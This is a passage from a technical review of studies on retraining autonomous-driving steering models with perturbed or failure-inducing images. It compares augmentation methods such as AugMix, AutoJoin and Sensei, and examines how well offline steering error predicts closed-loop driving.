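Two of the researchers from the simulator study later tried the idea on a full-sized car. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) trained a network similar to DAVE-2 on 150 drives along a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They trained a second version on the same images plus one perturbed copy of each, choosing the type and strength of each perturbation at random.

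Both versions completed all three runs in normal conditions. The researchers then tested each version three times in each of four other conditions: mud on the windshield, raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The original completed one of its 12 runs, on the wet road, and the retrained version completed all 12. The researchers alternated between the versions, so a change in the weather is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

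This is good evidence that training on artificial effects, even crude ones, can help with real ones, but it is weaker evidence about conditions the generator never produced. The 41 camera perturbations included synthetic raindrops, sun glare, and dark splatters that cover parts of the image much as mud does. Only the wet road had no obvious synthetic counterpart. Training a version without the raindrop, glare and splatter effects would have made the test much stricter.

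The car also drove the street where the model had trained, although the researchers trained in autumn and tested in winter, with different cars parked along the road. They did not train the original model for as long as the retrained one. The extra training seems unlikely to explain the result, since the original could already drive the street in normal conditions, but the experiment does not rule it out. Because the researchers chose the perturbations at random, the result, like DeepTest's, provides little evidence about whether selecting failures helps.

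### Real fog, snow and night

Larger tests on real bad-weather images exist for other driving tasks. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) turned clear images into synthetic fog, rain, snow and night scenes and used them to train a network that labels pixels. The network was tested on ACDC, a collection of real driving images taken in those conditions. The scores below are intersection over union in percent.

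| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 |
| Clear and synthetic weather | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 |
| Clear and real bad weather | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 |

The paper reports that synthetic images closed 42% of the overall gap between training on clear images and training on real bad-weather images. They closed 62% of the gap at night, but only 16% in snow, 9% in rain and none in fog. The largest improvement was on clear images. Generating images of a specific condition therefore does not guarantee a gain in the real one.

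Shapiro and colleagues also trained object detectors on clear images plus one other condition at a time. When the added images were real, training on rain, night or snow gave the best results in that same condition, but a detector trained on real fog scored 44.6 in real fog, while one trained on real snow scored 51.4. When the added images were synthetic, none of the three conditions tested gave the best results in its real counterpart. Synthetic night gave the best result in real fog, synthetic fog in real rain, and synthetic rain at real night.

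Most of the differences between the synthetic sets were under two points, and the comparison did not include a detector trained only on clear images. It is therefore unclear whether each synthetic condition helped broadly or none helped much. The results do suggest that a transformation's name is a poor predictor of which conditions it will help with.

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) describes a search for simulated scenes on which a pixel-labelling network does badly. A generative network then makes the scenes look like photographs. Retraining on these images improved the network's performance on real images more than retraining on plain simulator images or on images made by using a generative network only to change the weather. This supports retraining on simulated failures to improve performance on real images, provided the simulated images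 are realistic enough, but the paper does not test steering.

### What happens to clean driving?

Retraining may also make a model worse in the conditions it already handled. In the one-weight example, the size of the loss depends on the share p of foggy images in the training data. The best weight is

w = (1 − p/2) / (1 − 3p/4)

| Share of foggy images | Weight | Clean error | Fog error |
|---|---|---|---|
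| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 1.69 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows an extreme case of forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability because it continues training on new data without the old. The model now steers perfectly in fog but twice as sharply as it should in clear weather. Kim and colleagues apparently risked this in their surprise adequacy experiment with DAVE-2.

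Networks with many weights can do much better than the one-weight model. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each training batch clean, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. A small share of altered images may also be enough. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters very bright or dark pixels over the image. The error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, probably because networks can memorise rare examples. In the one-weight model, a 10% share of fog brings almost no benefit.

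Results for steering models are mixed. In Du and colleagues' experiment, strong transformations roughly doubled the error on unchanged images, and all ten selection methods that Zhang and colleagues tested made Epoch less accurate on such images. But on the real street, in normal conditions, the model trained on equal numbers of original and perturbed images stayed about 14% closer to the reference path than the original model did.

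In the simulator study, DAVE-2 appears to have trained only on perturbed images during its extra epoch, yet it completed more roads in clear weather than before. It drove less smoothly, though. Jitter, a measure of how quickly the car's position in the lane changes, rose from 2.32% to 5.20% in clear weather. Part of this rise may be because the team measured jitter only on roads the car completed, and the retrained model completed some that the original had not.

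A model can also forget what it learned in earlier rounds of retraining. Rusak and colleagues trained a classifier against a noise generator that kept changing to find the classifier's current weaknesses. To preserve earlier gains, they filled 20% of each batch with images with noise from previous versions of the generator. Without those images, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%. A developer who retrains on fog failures one month and glare failures the next would likewise do well to keep some foggy images in the training data.

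## Is it better than ordinary data augmentation?

Lambertenghi and colleagues chose their perturbations at random, without checking whether the model failed on them. This is ordinary augmentation, and it takes less work than searching for failures. The search is worth the extra work only if failure-inducing images improve a model more than random images made with the same transformations.

For steering models, there is only weak evidence that retraining on failure-inducing inputs works better than ordinary data augmentation. One team found a small advantage in training on the corruptions that hurt the model most, but a later study got results that were about as good or better with random corruptions. Searching for failure-inducing inputs has a clearer advantage for image classifiers, although the test used there favours it.

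### Four training sets and three costs

A fair comparison would start from one trained model and continue its training in four ways:

- on the old data alone, to measure the effect of more training;
- with newly recorded images added, to measure what the team could have gained by driving more;
- with randomly transformed images added;
- with images added from the same transformations, but only those on which the model fails.

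Selecting failures is useful to the extent that a model trained on them performs better than one trained on randomly chosen transformed images. The comparison has to account for the number of added images, the number of training steps and the compute used to search for failures.

Suppose 5% of randomly transformed images cause failures. Finding 500 failures then takes about 500 / 0.05 = 10,000 evaluations. A random sample of 500 transformed images would contain about 25 failures, so retraining on 500 failures instead gives the model about 20 times as many failures to learn from.

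An evaluation runs an image through the network once. A training step also computes how to change the weights, so it takes roughly three times as much compute. Training on 500 images for five epochs therefore takes about as much compute as 500 × 5 × 3 = 7,500 evaluations, which is less than the search's 10,000. With the combined compute of 17,500 evaluations, a team could instead skip the search and train for five epochs on about 1,170 random images, including 58 failures.

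Both comparisons are useful. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of images and training steps shows how much each image helps. Comparing them with equal total computing time, including the search, shows whether the search was a good use of that time. If people must check every image before training, the failures have another advantage, because 500 images take less than half as long to check as 1,170.

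The search also takes more evaluations as the model improves. If retraining cuts the failure rate to 1%, finding the next 500 failures takes 50,000 evaluations.

### When does the extra emphasis help?

Extra emphasis on failures helps when they share a visible feature, such as low sun, and are labeled correctly. The model can then learn a rule for those images without changing what it does on others. With random sampling, most training steps would use images the model already handles.

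Training with squared error already gives failures more weight to some extent, because an image's influence on the prediction grows with its error. Suppose the 5% of images that fail have an average error of 0.3 and the rest an average of 0.01. The failures then contribute 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 to the total influence and the others 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the failures have about 61% of the influence even without being selected.

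Selecting failures distorts the training data when the model cannot distinguish failing images from passing ones. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 images with fog so thick that bends are invisible. The road is straight in 950 of them and bends left in the other 50, which need a steering angle of 10°. The images look alike, so the best single prediction is the average angle, 0.5° to the left. The model passes on the straight roads and fails on the bends.

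Now the team adds 500 new failures, all of them bends. Bends make up 550 of the 1,500 foggy images, and the best answer becomes 3.7° to the left, so the car would steer off a straight road whenever the fog is thick. If the team added 500 random foggy images instead, about 25 would be bends and the best answer would stay at 0.5°.

This happens because the failure test uses the driver's steering angle, so it selects particular angles as well as particular images. A team can avoid this by selecting conditions instead. For example, it could find the fog density with the highest average error and train on every frame at that density, which would leave the mix of bends and straight roads unchanged.

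### Training on the worst level of each corruption

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, selected conditions in this way. They used nine corruptions: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to an image's red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. Blur, noise and distortion each had five levels, and each of the six colour changes had five darker and five lighter levels. Before training, they made 75 altered copies of the whole dataset, one for each level.

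The team measured how far each altered dataset was from the original with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard image network extracts from two sets of pictures. They then spaced the levels more closely where the steering model's accuracy changed quickly with this distance.

In each round of training, the program tests the current model on every level of the nine corruptions and finds the level of each at which the model performs worst. It adds those nine altered datasets to the clean data, trains the model for several epochs and tests it again. When training on one level makes the model better at it, the program can switch to another. In a final stage, it trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall.

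The researchers calculated the percentage of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 (presumably degrees) of the correct angle, then averaged the six percentages to get mean accuracy. An error of 5° counts as correct at four of the six limits, so it scores 67%. Because the widest limits are generous, a model can score high without steering precisely.

They tested the models on clean images, on the nine corruptions one at a time, on six mixtures of all nine, and on seven corruptions absent from training. The unseen corruptions were snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The table shows the change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a model with DAVE-2's design trained only on clean images. The data come from SullyChen, a public recording of one long drive.

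| Training method | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 altered datasets | −0.44 | 19.97 | 11.97 | 7.92 |
| AugMix | −5.23 | 15.01 | 15.45 | 8.85 |
| MaxUp | −7.79 | 12.83 | 16.01 | 5.54 |
| Adversarial changes to internal features | −0.65 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 8.17 |
| Worst levels, standard network | 0.93 | 20.74 | 17.74 | 9.06 |
| Worst levels, enlarged network | 2.12 | 23.92 | 22.12 | 13.81 |

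The enlarged network has an extra branch that processes the image's spatial frequencies, so its results also depend on that design change. The fairest test of selecting the worst levels is therefore to compare the standard network trained on those levels with the same network trained on all 75 datasets. The network trained on the worst levels did better by 1.4 points on clean images, 0.8 on single corruptions, 5.8 on combined ones and 1.1 on unseen ones.

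Part of that advantage could come from the amount of data. The model trained on every level saw 76 versions of each frame per epoch, including the clean one, while the model trained on the worst levels saw ten. The researchers report that their method did better after 2,500 seconds than the others did after 25,000. But adding every level at once is a form of ordinary augmentation that takes a lot of computation. The obvious missing comparison is with a model trained on one random level of each corruption per round, which would use the same number of images as their method and need no search.

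The small differences are also hard to trust. The researchers gave no error bars, saying they would take too much computation. The paper lists its full method's results on SullyChen twice, apparently for the same network, with gains on clean images of 2.12 in one table and 1.46 in another. On single corruptions the two tables differ by about a point, more than the advantage of selecting the worst levels over using them all.

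*Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021 preprint) samples the drive at five frames per second and splits about 10,000 images at random, so it has the same leakage problem as DeepTest. The leakage should help every method, so it inflates the accuracies more than the differences between methods.

### Where the gains came from

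The preprint also gives separate results for each corruption on the standard network. The averages below, taken over the five strengths, are calculated from its figures.

| Unseen corruption | Clean training only | Trained on worst levels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 52.5% | 80.5% | +28.0 |
| Snow | 55.8% | 72.1% | +16.2 |
| Fog | 53.0% | 67.9% | +14.9 |
| JPEG compression | 86.3% | 89.4% | +3.2 |
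| Zoom blur | 81.9% | 83.7% | +1.8 |
| Pixelation | 88.2% | 89.6% | +1.4 |
| Motion blur | 66.0% | 63.9% | −2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement was on the three weather effects. All three whiten the picture, and the training corruptions included lighter images and weaker colours. The model got worse on motion blur at every strength, even though it had trained on another kind of blur.

The headline gains come from extreme cases. The preprint's largest gain, 48.9 points, came from images in which the program had set every pixel's green value to its maximum. The red and blue channels still showed the road, so the model could learn to do without green, but few cameras would produce such a picture.

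### AugMix, a recipe that ignores failures

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed procedure to augment images randomly. It makes three altered versions of an image, each with one to three randomly chosen operations of random strength. It blends the three with random weights, then blends the result with the original. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the original makes up 40% of the final image, the altered versions contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Blending gives varied images without letting a long chain of changes destroy the picture.

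AugMix also trains a classifier to give similar probabilities for an image and two blended versions of it. On the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the average error of four classifiers from 29.0% to 12.5%. Adversarial training, which searches for difficult images, reduced the error only to 27.2%, so searching for hard images does not necessarily work better than varied random augmentation.

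Shen and colleagues compared their method with AugMix on five steering datasets: SullyChen, one from Audi, two sizes of a Honda dataset, and one from Waymo. Their method beat AugMix by 2 to 14 points on clean images, 3 to 16 on single corruptions, 1 to 12 on combined corruptions, and 0.7 to 5.3 on unseen ones. The results also depended on the network. With a Comma.ai design, the two methods were almost level on combined corruptions, and with the much larger ResNet-152, both lowered accuracy on clean images.

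The two methods use different transformations, so these margins don't isolate the benefit of selecting bad cases. AugMix's standard operations leave out blur, noise and brightness, which the other model was trained on. They also include rotation and sideways translation, which can change the correct steering angle. If the team kept these operations, some of AugMix's training labels were wrong, which might explain why it lost 5 points on clean SullyChen images and 8 on clean Audi images. AugMix's training rule also needs class probabilities, so the team must have adapted or dropped it for steering.

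### AutoJoin's random corruptions

The best evidence for random augmentation on steering models comes from *AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022). *AutoJoin* used the same nine corruptions but did not check which ones the model handled poorly. Yu Shen and Weizi Li worked on both studies, so the later team knew first-hand the method it was trying to beat.

AutoJoin counts the darker and lighter versions of each colour change separately, which makes 15 corruptions. It goes through them in a shuffled order, applying one to each training image at a random strength between zero and a limit c. Training begins with clean images, at c = 0. After each epoch in which the training error falls, AutoJoin raises c by a tenth of the maximum strength.

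The method also gives the network a second task. An encoder turns the corrupted image into a set of internal features. One part of the network predicts the steering angle from these features, while a decoder tries to reconstruct the clean image. The program minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = λ₁ · (reconstruction error) + λ₂ · |predicted angle − recorded angle|

The reconstruction error is based on squared differences between pixels. The team set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10 on three datasets, and swapped these values on Waymo's. They remove the decoder after training, so it adds no computation during driving.

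The table gives mean accuracy on SullyChen with DAVE-2's design. It includes two simplified versions of AutoJoin that help separate the effects of its parts.

| Training method | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 86.19 | 66.19 | 38.50 | 67.38 |
| AugMix | 86.24 | 79.46 | 49.94 | 74.73 |
| Worst levels | 87.35 | 84.71 | 53.74 | 78.49 |
| AutoJoin without decoder | 88.30 | 85.75 | 62.96 | 81.09 |
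| AutoJoin with five fixed strengths | 86.43 | 83.19 | 61.97 | 78.51 |
| AutoJoin | 89.46 | 86.90 | 64.67 | 81.86 |

Without its decoder, AutoJoin is ordinary augmentation with gradually stronger corruptions. This version still beat training on the worst corruption levels in all four tests, by about 1 point on clean images and single corruptions, 9 on combined corruptions and 3 on unseen ones. Their average absolute errors were almost equal on clean images (3.09 and 3.08), but AutoJoin's random corruptions gave a lower error on unseen conditions (5.33 against 6.01).

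Some of that advantage may come from AutoJoin's continuous range of strengths. A version that used only the five strengths from the earlier study, and no longer guaranteed equal use of darker and lighter images, fell slightly behind worst-level training on clean images and single corruptions. It matched worst-level training on unseen corruptions and beat it by 8 points on combined ones. This version kept the decoder, so the comparison still does not isolate the effect of choosing random or worst levels.

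The combined results seem especially unstable. AutoJoin's score rose from 64.67 to 66.27 when only the fixed mix of darker and lighter images was removed, and to 67.72 when only the continuous strengths were removed, but it fell to 61.97 with both removed. With only six mixtures in the test and no reported spread between runs, a difference of a few points may not be meaningful.

On the other three datasets, AutoJoin did best on unseen corruptions but did not have the best result in every test. The Audi results come from a model with DAVE-2's design, and the Honda and Waymo results come from the larger ResNet-50.

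| Dataset and method | Clean | Single | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi, AugMix | 78.04 | 73.94 | 58.22 | 71.54 |
| Audi, worst levels | 80.50 | 78.84 | 67.40 | 75.30 |
| Audi, AutoJoin | 84.70 | 83.70 | 79.12 | 80.31 |
| Honda, AugMix | 90.57 | 86.82 | 64.01 | 84.34 |
| Honda, worst levels | 97.07 | 93.08 | 70.53 | 87.91 |
| Honda, AutoJoin | 96.46 | 94.58 | 70.70 | 91.92 |
| Waymo, AugMix | 61.74 | 60.83 | 56.34 | 59.78 |
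| Waymo, worst levels | 64.77 | 64.07 | 61.67 | 63.93 |
| Waymo, AutoJoin | 64.91 | 63.84 | 58.74 | 64.17 |

In these tests, AugMix no longer harmed accuracy on clean images from SullyChen or Audi. It gained 0.05 and 0.04 points over training on clean images alone, whereas in the earlier study it had lost 5.23 and 8.24. The gains from worst-level training also shrank, for example from 32.7 points to 15.9 on unseen corruptions of the Audi images. How the teams set up the same methods therefore mattered at least as much as most of the differences between methods.

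MaxUp, another method in both studies, makes several random versions of an image and trains on the one with the largest error. Its results in the later study varied by dataset. It beat worst-level training on Audi's combined and unseen corruptions, but lowered clean accuracy on SullyChen by 7 points.

Villarreal and colleagues describe AutoJoin's improvement on clean images as up to 300%. On SullyChen, this means AutoJoin gained 3.3 points over ordinary training, nearly three times the 1.2 points gained from the worst levels.

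The researchers also report that AutoJoin cuts the time per epoch by 83% relative to worst-level training. On the Honda data, an epoch took 131 seconds with AutoJoin, 164 with AugMix and 785 with worst-level training. But a worst-level epoch contains ten times as many images, so AutoJoin was slower per image than worst-level training, probably because of its decoder and because it creates its corruptions during training. AutoJoin still finished training sooner, because the team trained every model for 500 epochs and AutoJoin therefore processed a tenth as many images. It also avoided generating 2.1 million images in advance.

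### Searching for a hard version of every image

There is better evidence for the search itself in image classification. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a program called Sensei on 15 classifiers of traffic signs, clothing, everyday objects, house numbers and faces. Its aim is to choose the weights θ that minimize the average, over all training images x with labels y, of

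max L(θ, t(ρ, x), y)

Here t(ρ, x) is the image x after a transformation with settings ρ, L is the classifier's error, and the maximum is over the allowed settings. The classifier therefore trains on the version of each image that gives the largest error.

Checking every setting would take too long, so Sensei uses a genetic search. It keeps several lists of settings for each image and makes new ones by combining two lists or changing a value. For example, it might combine (rotate 5°, shift 2 pixels, shear 0.05) and (rotate −10°, shift −3 pixels, shear 0.1) into (rotate 5°, shift −3 pixels, shear 0.1). It trains on the version with the largest error and starts the next epoch's search from the most difficult settings. Sensei uses one version of each original image per epoch, so the search does not change how often each label appears.

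Gao and colleagues compared this with one random version per epoch and with the worst of ten random versions. They measured robust accuracy, which counts a test image as correct only if the classifier is right on every transformed version they test. The table gives averages over the classifiers. The averages for six transformations exclude the face classifiers.

| Training images | Three transformations | Six transformations |
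|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 4.84% | 0.51% |
| One random version | 65.75% | 43.76% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 75.33% | 59.38% |
| Sensei | 79.89% | 65.99% |

Sensei beat random augmentation by 14 points with three transformations and 22 with six. About two thirds of each gain came from taking the worst of ten. The team averaged five runs of each experiment, and Sensei beat random augmentation for every classifier, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

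The measure makes modest improvements look large. If a classifier is right on 99% of versions and its errors are independent, its chance of being right on all 100 versions of an image is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.5%, the chance is 61%. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult images, so the effect is weaker in practice. Still, a method that trains on the worst case has an advantage when the test also counts the worst case.

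The search also slows training, because it requires ten extra evaluations per image in every epoch, one for each candidate. For three classifiers, training took about six times as long as normal. A version that skips images the classifier already handles well took an average of 25% less training time than the worst-of-ten method. The team did not give random augmentation the extra computing time.

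The study also tested the usual approach of finding a trained model's failures, adding them to its training data and retraining it. The averages for random augmentation in the table below are calculated from the individual classifiers' results with three transformations.

| Images | Random versions throughout training | Retraining on failures | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 73.3% | 78.3% | 88.2% |
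| Clothing | 63.0% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Everyday objects | 57.4% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| Faces | 71.6% | 70.2% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 65.6% | 68.3% | 80.2% |

Retraining on a fixed set of failures did better than random augmentation on three of the five kinds of image and worse on the other two. Its average was slightly lower because it lost 14 points on everyday objects. The comparison is not quite fair, since the retrained models had only five extra epochs while the others saw transformed images almost throughout training. Still, the large gains came from searching for failures again as the classifier changed, which most retraining studies do not do.

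Sensei would need changes before it could train a steering model. Its transformations include rotation, translation and shear, which can change the correct steering angle. If the program kept the original angle as the label, the search would favour images with wrong labels.

### Counterexamples for a car detector

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) tested failure selection on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. A program composed artificial scenes from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Because the program set the cars' positions, every label was correct.

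The team first trained the detector on 1,500 random scenes, then added 750 scenes on which it had failed, defined as precision or recall below 0.75. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars it finds. For comparison, the team trained another detector with ordinary augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original pictures.

Across five test sets, ordinary augmentation raised precision by 4.9 points and recall by 4.5. Training on failures found by random search raised them by 14.4 and 14.6, about 10 points more on each measure. But those failures were also new scenes, while ordinary augmentation only altered copies of old ones. The team did not train a detector on 750 new random scenes chosen without checking for failures, so the new scenes could explain much of the difference.

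The test sets also consisted entirely of scenes on which the original detector had failed. On ordinary scenes, it already had a precision of 98.5%, and the best version reached 99.7% after three rounds of adding failures. These ordinary scenes are a better guide to overall accuracy, though they came from the same generator.

Varied failures were more useful than those found by narrowing the search. Sampling evenly across the possible scenes gave the best overall results, raising precision by 16.1 points and recall by 14.6. Concentrating the search on promising areas raised precision by a similar amount but recall by only 6.2 points. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a testing toolkit that includes the same approach, notes that active searches efficiently find failures that resemble one another, while passive sampling suits a team that wants variety.

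The study gives unusually clear figures for how much searching it takes to find failures. Random sampling found 103 failures in 10,000 attempts, so adding only failures to the training data gives them about 97 times their natural share among the added images. Sampling evenly found 287. The team also identified features that the failures shared, such as particular cars and backgrounds, and focusing the search on these raised the total to 329. The detector did about as well with 250 images from this focused search as with 750 from random sampling.

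Each failure took an average of 30 seconds to find by random sampling and 92 seconds by even sampling. At those rates, collecting the 1,500 failures that the team used for training and testing would take 12.5 or 38 hours. In a separate experiment with repeated retraining, the first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. This slowdown suggests that the detector was improving on the generator's scenes, but also that each new round of retraining brought less benefit and required more search time.

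### Newer tests and more expensive images

Search time matters more with diffusion models, because generating an image can take much longer than testing it. If each image takes two seconds and 5% cause failures, finding 500 failures takes about 5.6 hours, while generating 500 random images takes 17 minutes. The team could have used those 5.6 hours to make 10,000 random images for training. Shapiro and colleagues' 2025 study of synthetic weather tested augmentation but not the selection of failures.

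Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison on steering models included choosing images at random, but the other methods chose them by measures such as coverage, surprise and variety, not by whether the model had failed on them.

None of these studies isolates the value of selecting failures on a steering model. A small change to Shen and colleagues' experiment would come close. The team could train one model on the worst level of each corruption and another on a random level, with the same network, number of images and training steps. They would need to repeat both with several random seeds and test them on roads absent from training. A third model could skip the search and use the saved computing time to train on more random images.

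## Does a lower steering error keep the car on the road?

Most of the gains described so far are reductions in offline error, the difference between predicted and recorded steering angles on stored images. The sequence of stored images stays the same whatever the model predicts, whereas in a closed-loop test the model steers the vehicle, so a wrong prediction changes the next camera image.

A lower offline error often goes with better driving, but not always. In one experiment, retraining halved a model's squared error on its original test roads, but in two of the experiment's three versions the model drove off those roads slightly more often than before.

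### The same error on two different paths

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travels along a straight road at 15 metres per second, and its steering model always points the road wheels 1° too far left. The car follows a circle with a radius of 2.7 / tan 1°, or about 155 metres. In one second it covers 15 metres and moves sideways by

15² / (2 × 155) = 0.73 metres

After two seconds the car is 2.9 metres off course. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it would cross the lane line after about 1.1 seconds.

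Now suppose the error switches between 1° left and 1° right every 0.05 seconds, the time between frames at 20 frames per second. The car turns left by 0.28° in the first interval and turns back in the next. On average it points 0.14° to the left, so it drifts only about 4 centimetres sideways over 15 metres. Even this drift would disappear if the first error lasted half an interval, because the car would then swing equally to both sides.

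Both models have an MSE of exactly 1 squared degree, and retraining that removed the error would cut it to zero in either model. This would keep the car in its lane if the error was constant, but would barely change the car's path if the error alternated.

The calculation leaves out one thing that a closed-loop test includes, which is that a model may notice the car is off centre and steer back. Suppose a model has a constant error of 0.5° to the left, but also steers 0.7° to the right for every metre the car is left of centre. The car drifts until the two cancel, at 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.7 metres, and stays in its lane. If the model's correction is only half as strong, the car settles 1.4 metres from the centre, well over the line. (A model must also respond to the car's direction, or the car will weave, but this does not change where it settles.)

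If all the test images come from the centre of the lane, both of these models have an offline error of 0.5°, and the test doesn't measure how well either one recovers. Adding fog to the images doesn't help, because the foggy copies show the road from the same position.

### 45 driving models in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely offline error is related to driving performance. They trained 45 models in CARLA, a city driving simulator, varying the network, the training method and the amount of data (0.2 to 80 hours). The models received route instructions, such as "turn left at the next intersection", and predicted only the steering. An automated expert supplied the throttle and brake.

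Each driving test consisted of 25 trips with other traffic. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between a model's MSE and the share of trips it completed was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It rose to 0.54 when the team added test recordings in which the expert's steering had been disturbed, and to 0.77 when they also added images from two side cameras. The extra images show the road from unusual angles, so they test whether a model can recover.

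The team calculated these correlations after discarding the half of the models with the highest offline error. Narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation, so the correlations across all the models were probably stronger. But a developer who retrains a fairly good model is usually choosing between two fairly good models, so the weaker correlations are the relevant ones.

Other offline measures did better than MSE on ordinary images. The mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes, had a correlation of 0.61. Counting the images on which the error exceeds a set fraction of the correct angle gave a correlation of 0.64. Adding up errors over several time steps brought no further improvement, although it should single out steady errors like the one in the worked example.

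Of two models with similar offline errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. This suggests that in a town with intersections, a brief, large mistake can matter more than a small, steady one.

The study also compared models that differed in only one aspect of their training. The numbers of completed trips in the table below are calculated from the reported success rates.

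| Change in training | Test town | MSE before | MSE after | Trips completed before | Trips completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation added | Familiar | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 19 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random augmentation added | New | 0.0166 | 0.0051 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Sharp turns sampled more often | New | 0.0065 | 0.0066 | 9 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Disturbed steering added, one camera | New | 0.0066 | 0.0077 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
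| Data increased from 5 to 25 hours | Familiar | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 15 of 25 | 19 of 25 |

Random augmentation almost doubled the model's steering error in the familiar town, but the model drove at least as well there and much better in the new town. A team that judged the model only by its clean error in familiar conditions would have rejected it. Each test had 25 trips, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

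These rows show some of the largest disagreements between the two kinds of test. In six of 12 such comparisons, each with two to four models, the model with the lowest MSE also drove best. Picking a model at random would have found the best driver in four or five.

Closed-loop measures aren't always strongly correlated either. The share of trips completed correlated well with the average distance covered towards the goal (0.80) and the distance driven between infractions (0.77), but those two distances had a correlation of only 0.44. Codevilla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several closed-loop measures.

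### Passing offline, failing online

Ul Haq and colleagues compared the pass-or-fail results of offline and online tests. They connected two models from the Udacity contest, Autumn and Chauffeur, to the commercial driving simulator PreScan and generated 50 scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather. In the offline test, each model predicted steering angles for images from a drive that the simulator controlled, and passed if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°. In the online test, the model steered the car, and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

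The two tests disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every disagreement, the model passed offline and failed online. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* extends the comparison to 90 scenarios and a third model, Komanda, with these results:

| Model | Passed both tests | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both tests |
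|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Taken together, the models failed online in 97% of the scenarios they had failed offline and in 77% of those they had passed offline. Passing offline therefore gave little assurance that a model would pass online. Offline failures reliably predicted online failures, but partly because the models failed most online tests anyway.

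In one scenario, the model's error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers attribute this to small errors accumulating. A simple calculation supports this explanation. At 30 km/h, a constant error of 1° would move a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase 1.5 metres sideways in about 2.6 seconds.

The offline limit of 2.5° seems too high. The team chose it as the error that would carry a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, or over 22.5 metres. A car travelling straight at 2.5° to the road would drift one metre over that distance. But a car whose front wheels are turned by 2.5° follows a curve, and would end up about 4 metres off centre. An error of only 0.6° would be enough to take it one metre off centre.

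If the angles are those of the road wheels, as the team's scale implies, the offline and online tests disagree partly because the offline limit is more lenient. The researchers say that halving the offline limit to 1.25° would not change their conclusions, but an error half that size is enough to move the car a metre.

They also looked for conditions under which a developer could trust the offline result and skip the simulation, which took up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario. The most accurate rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time and applied only to the Chauffeur model on straight roads with paved surroundings. A rule for predicting disagreement was much more accurate. On curved roads, the offline and simulation results for the Autumn model disagreed about 95% of the time.

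### The last three seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison with Autumn and Chauffeur and judged offline error much more favourably. They also objected to two features of the original study.

The offline and online tests used different images. The simulator's autopilot kept the car near the centre of the lane, so the offline images did not include the views the model received as it drifted off the road. The offline error was also averaged over the whole scenario, so a model that steered well for a minute and badly for three seconds could still have a low error.

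Stocco and colleagues therefore looked only at the 63 images from the three seconds before the car left the road. For each one, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering angle in that image as the correct answer. They counted an average error of at least 0.1 on the steering scale, the same limit as in the original study, as an offline failure.

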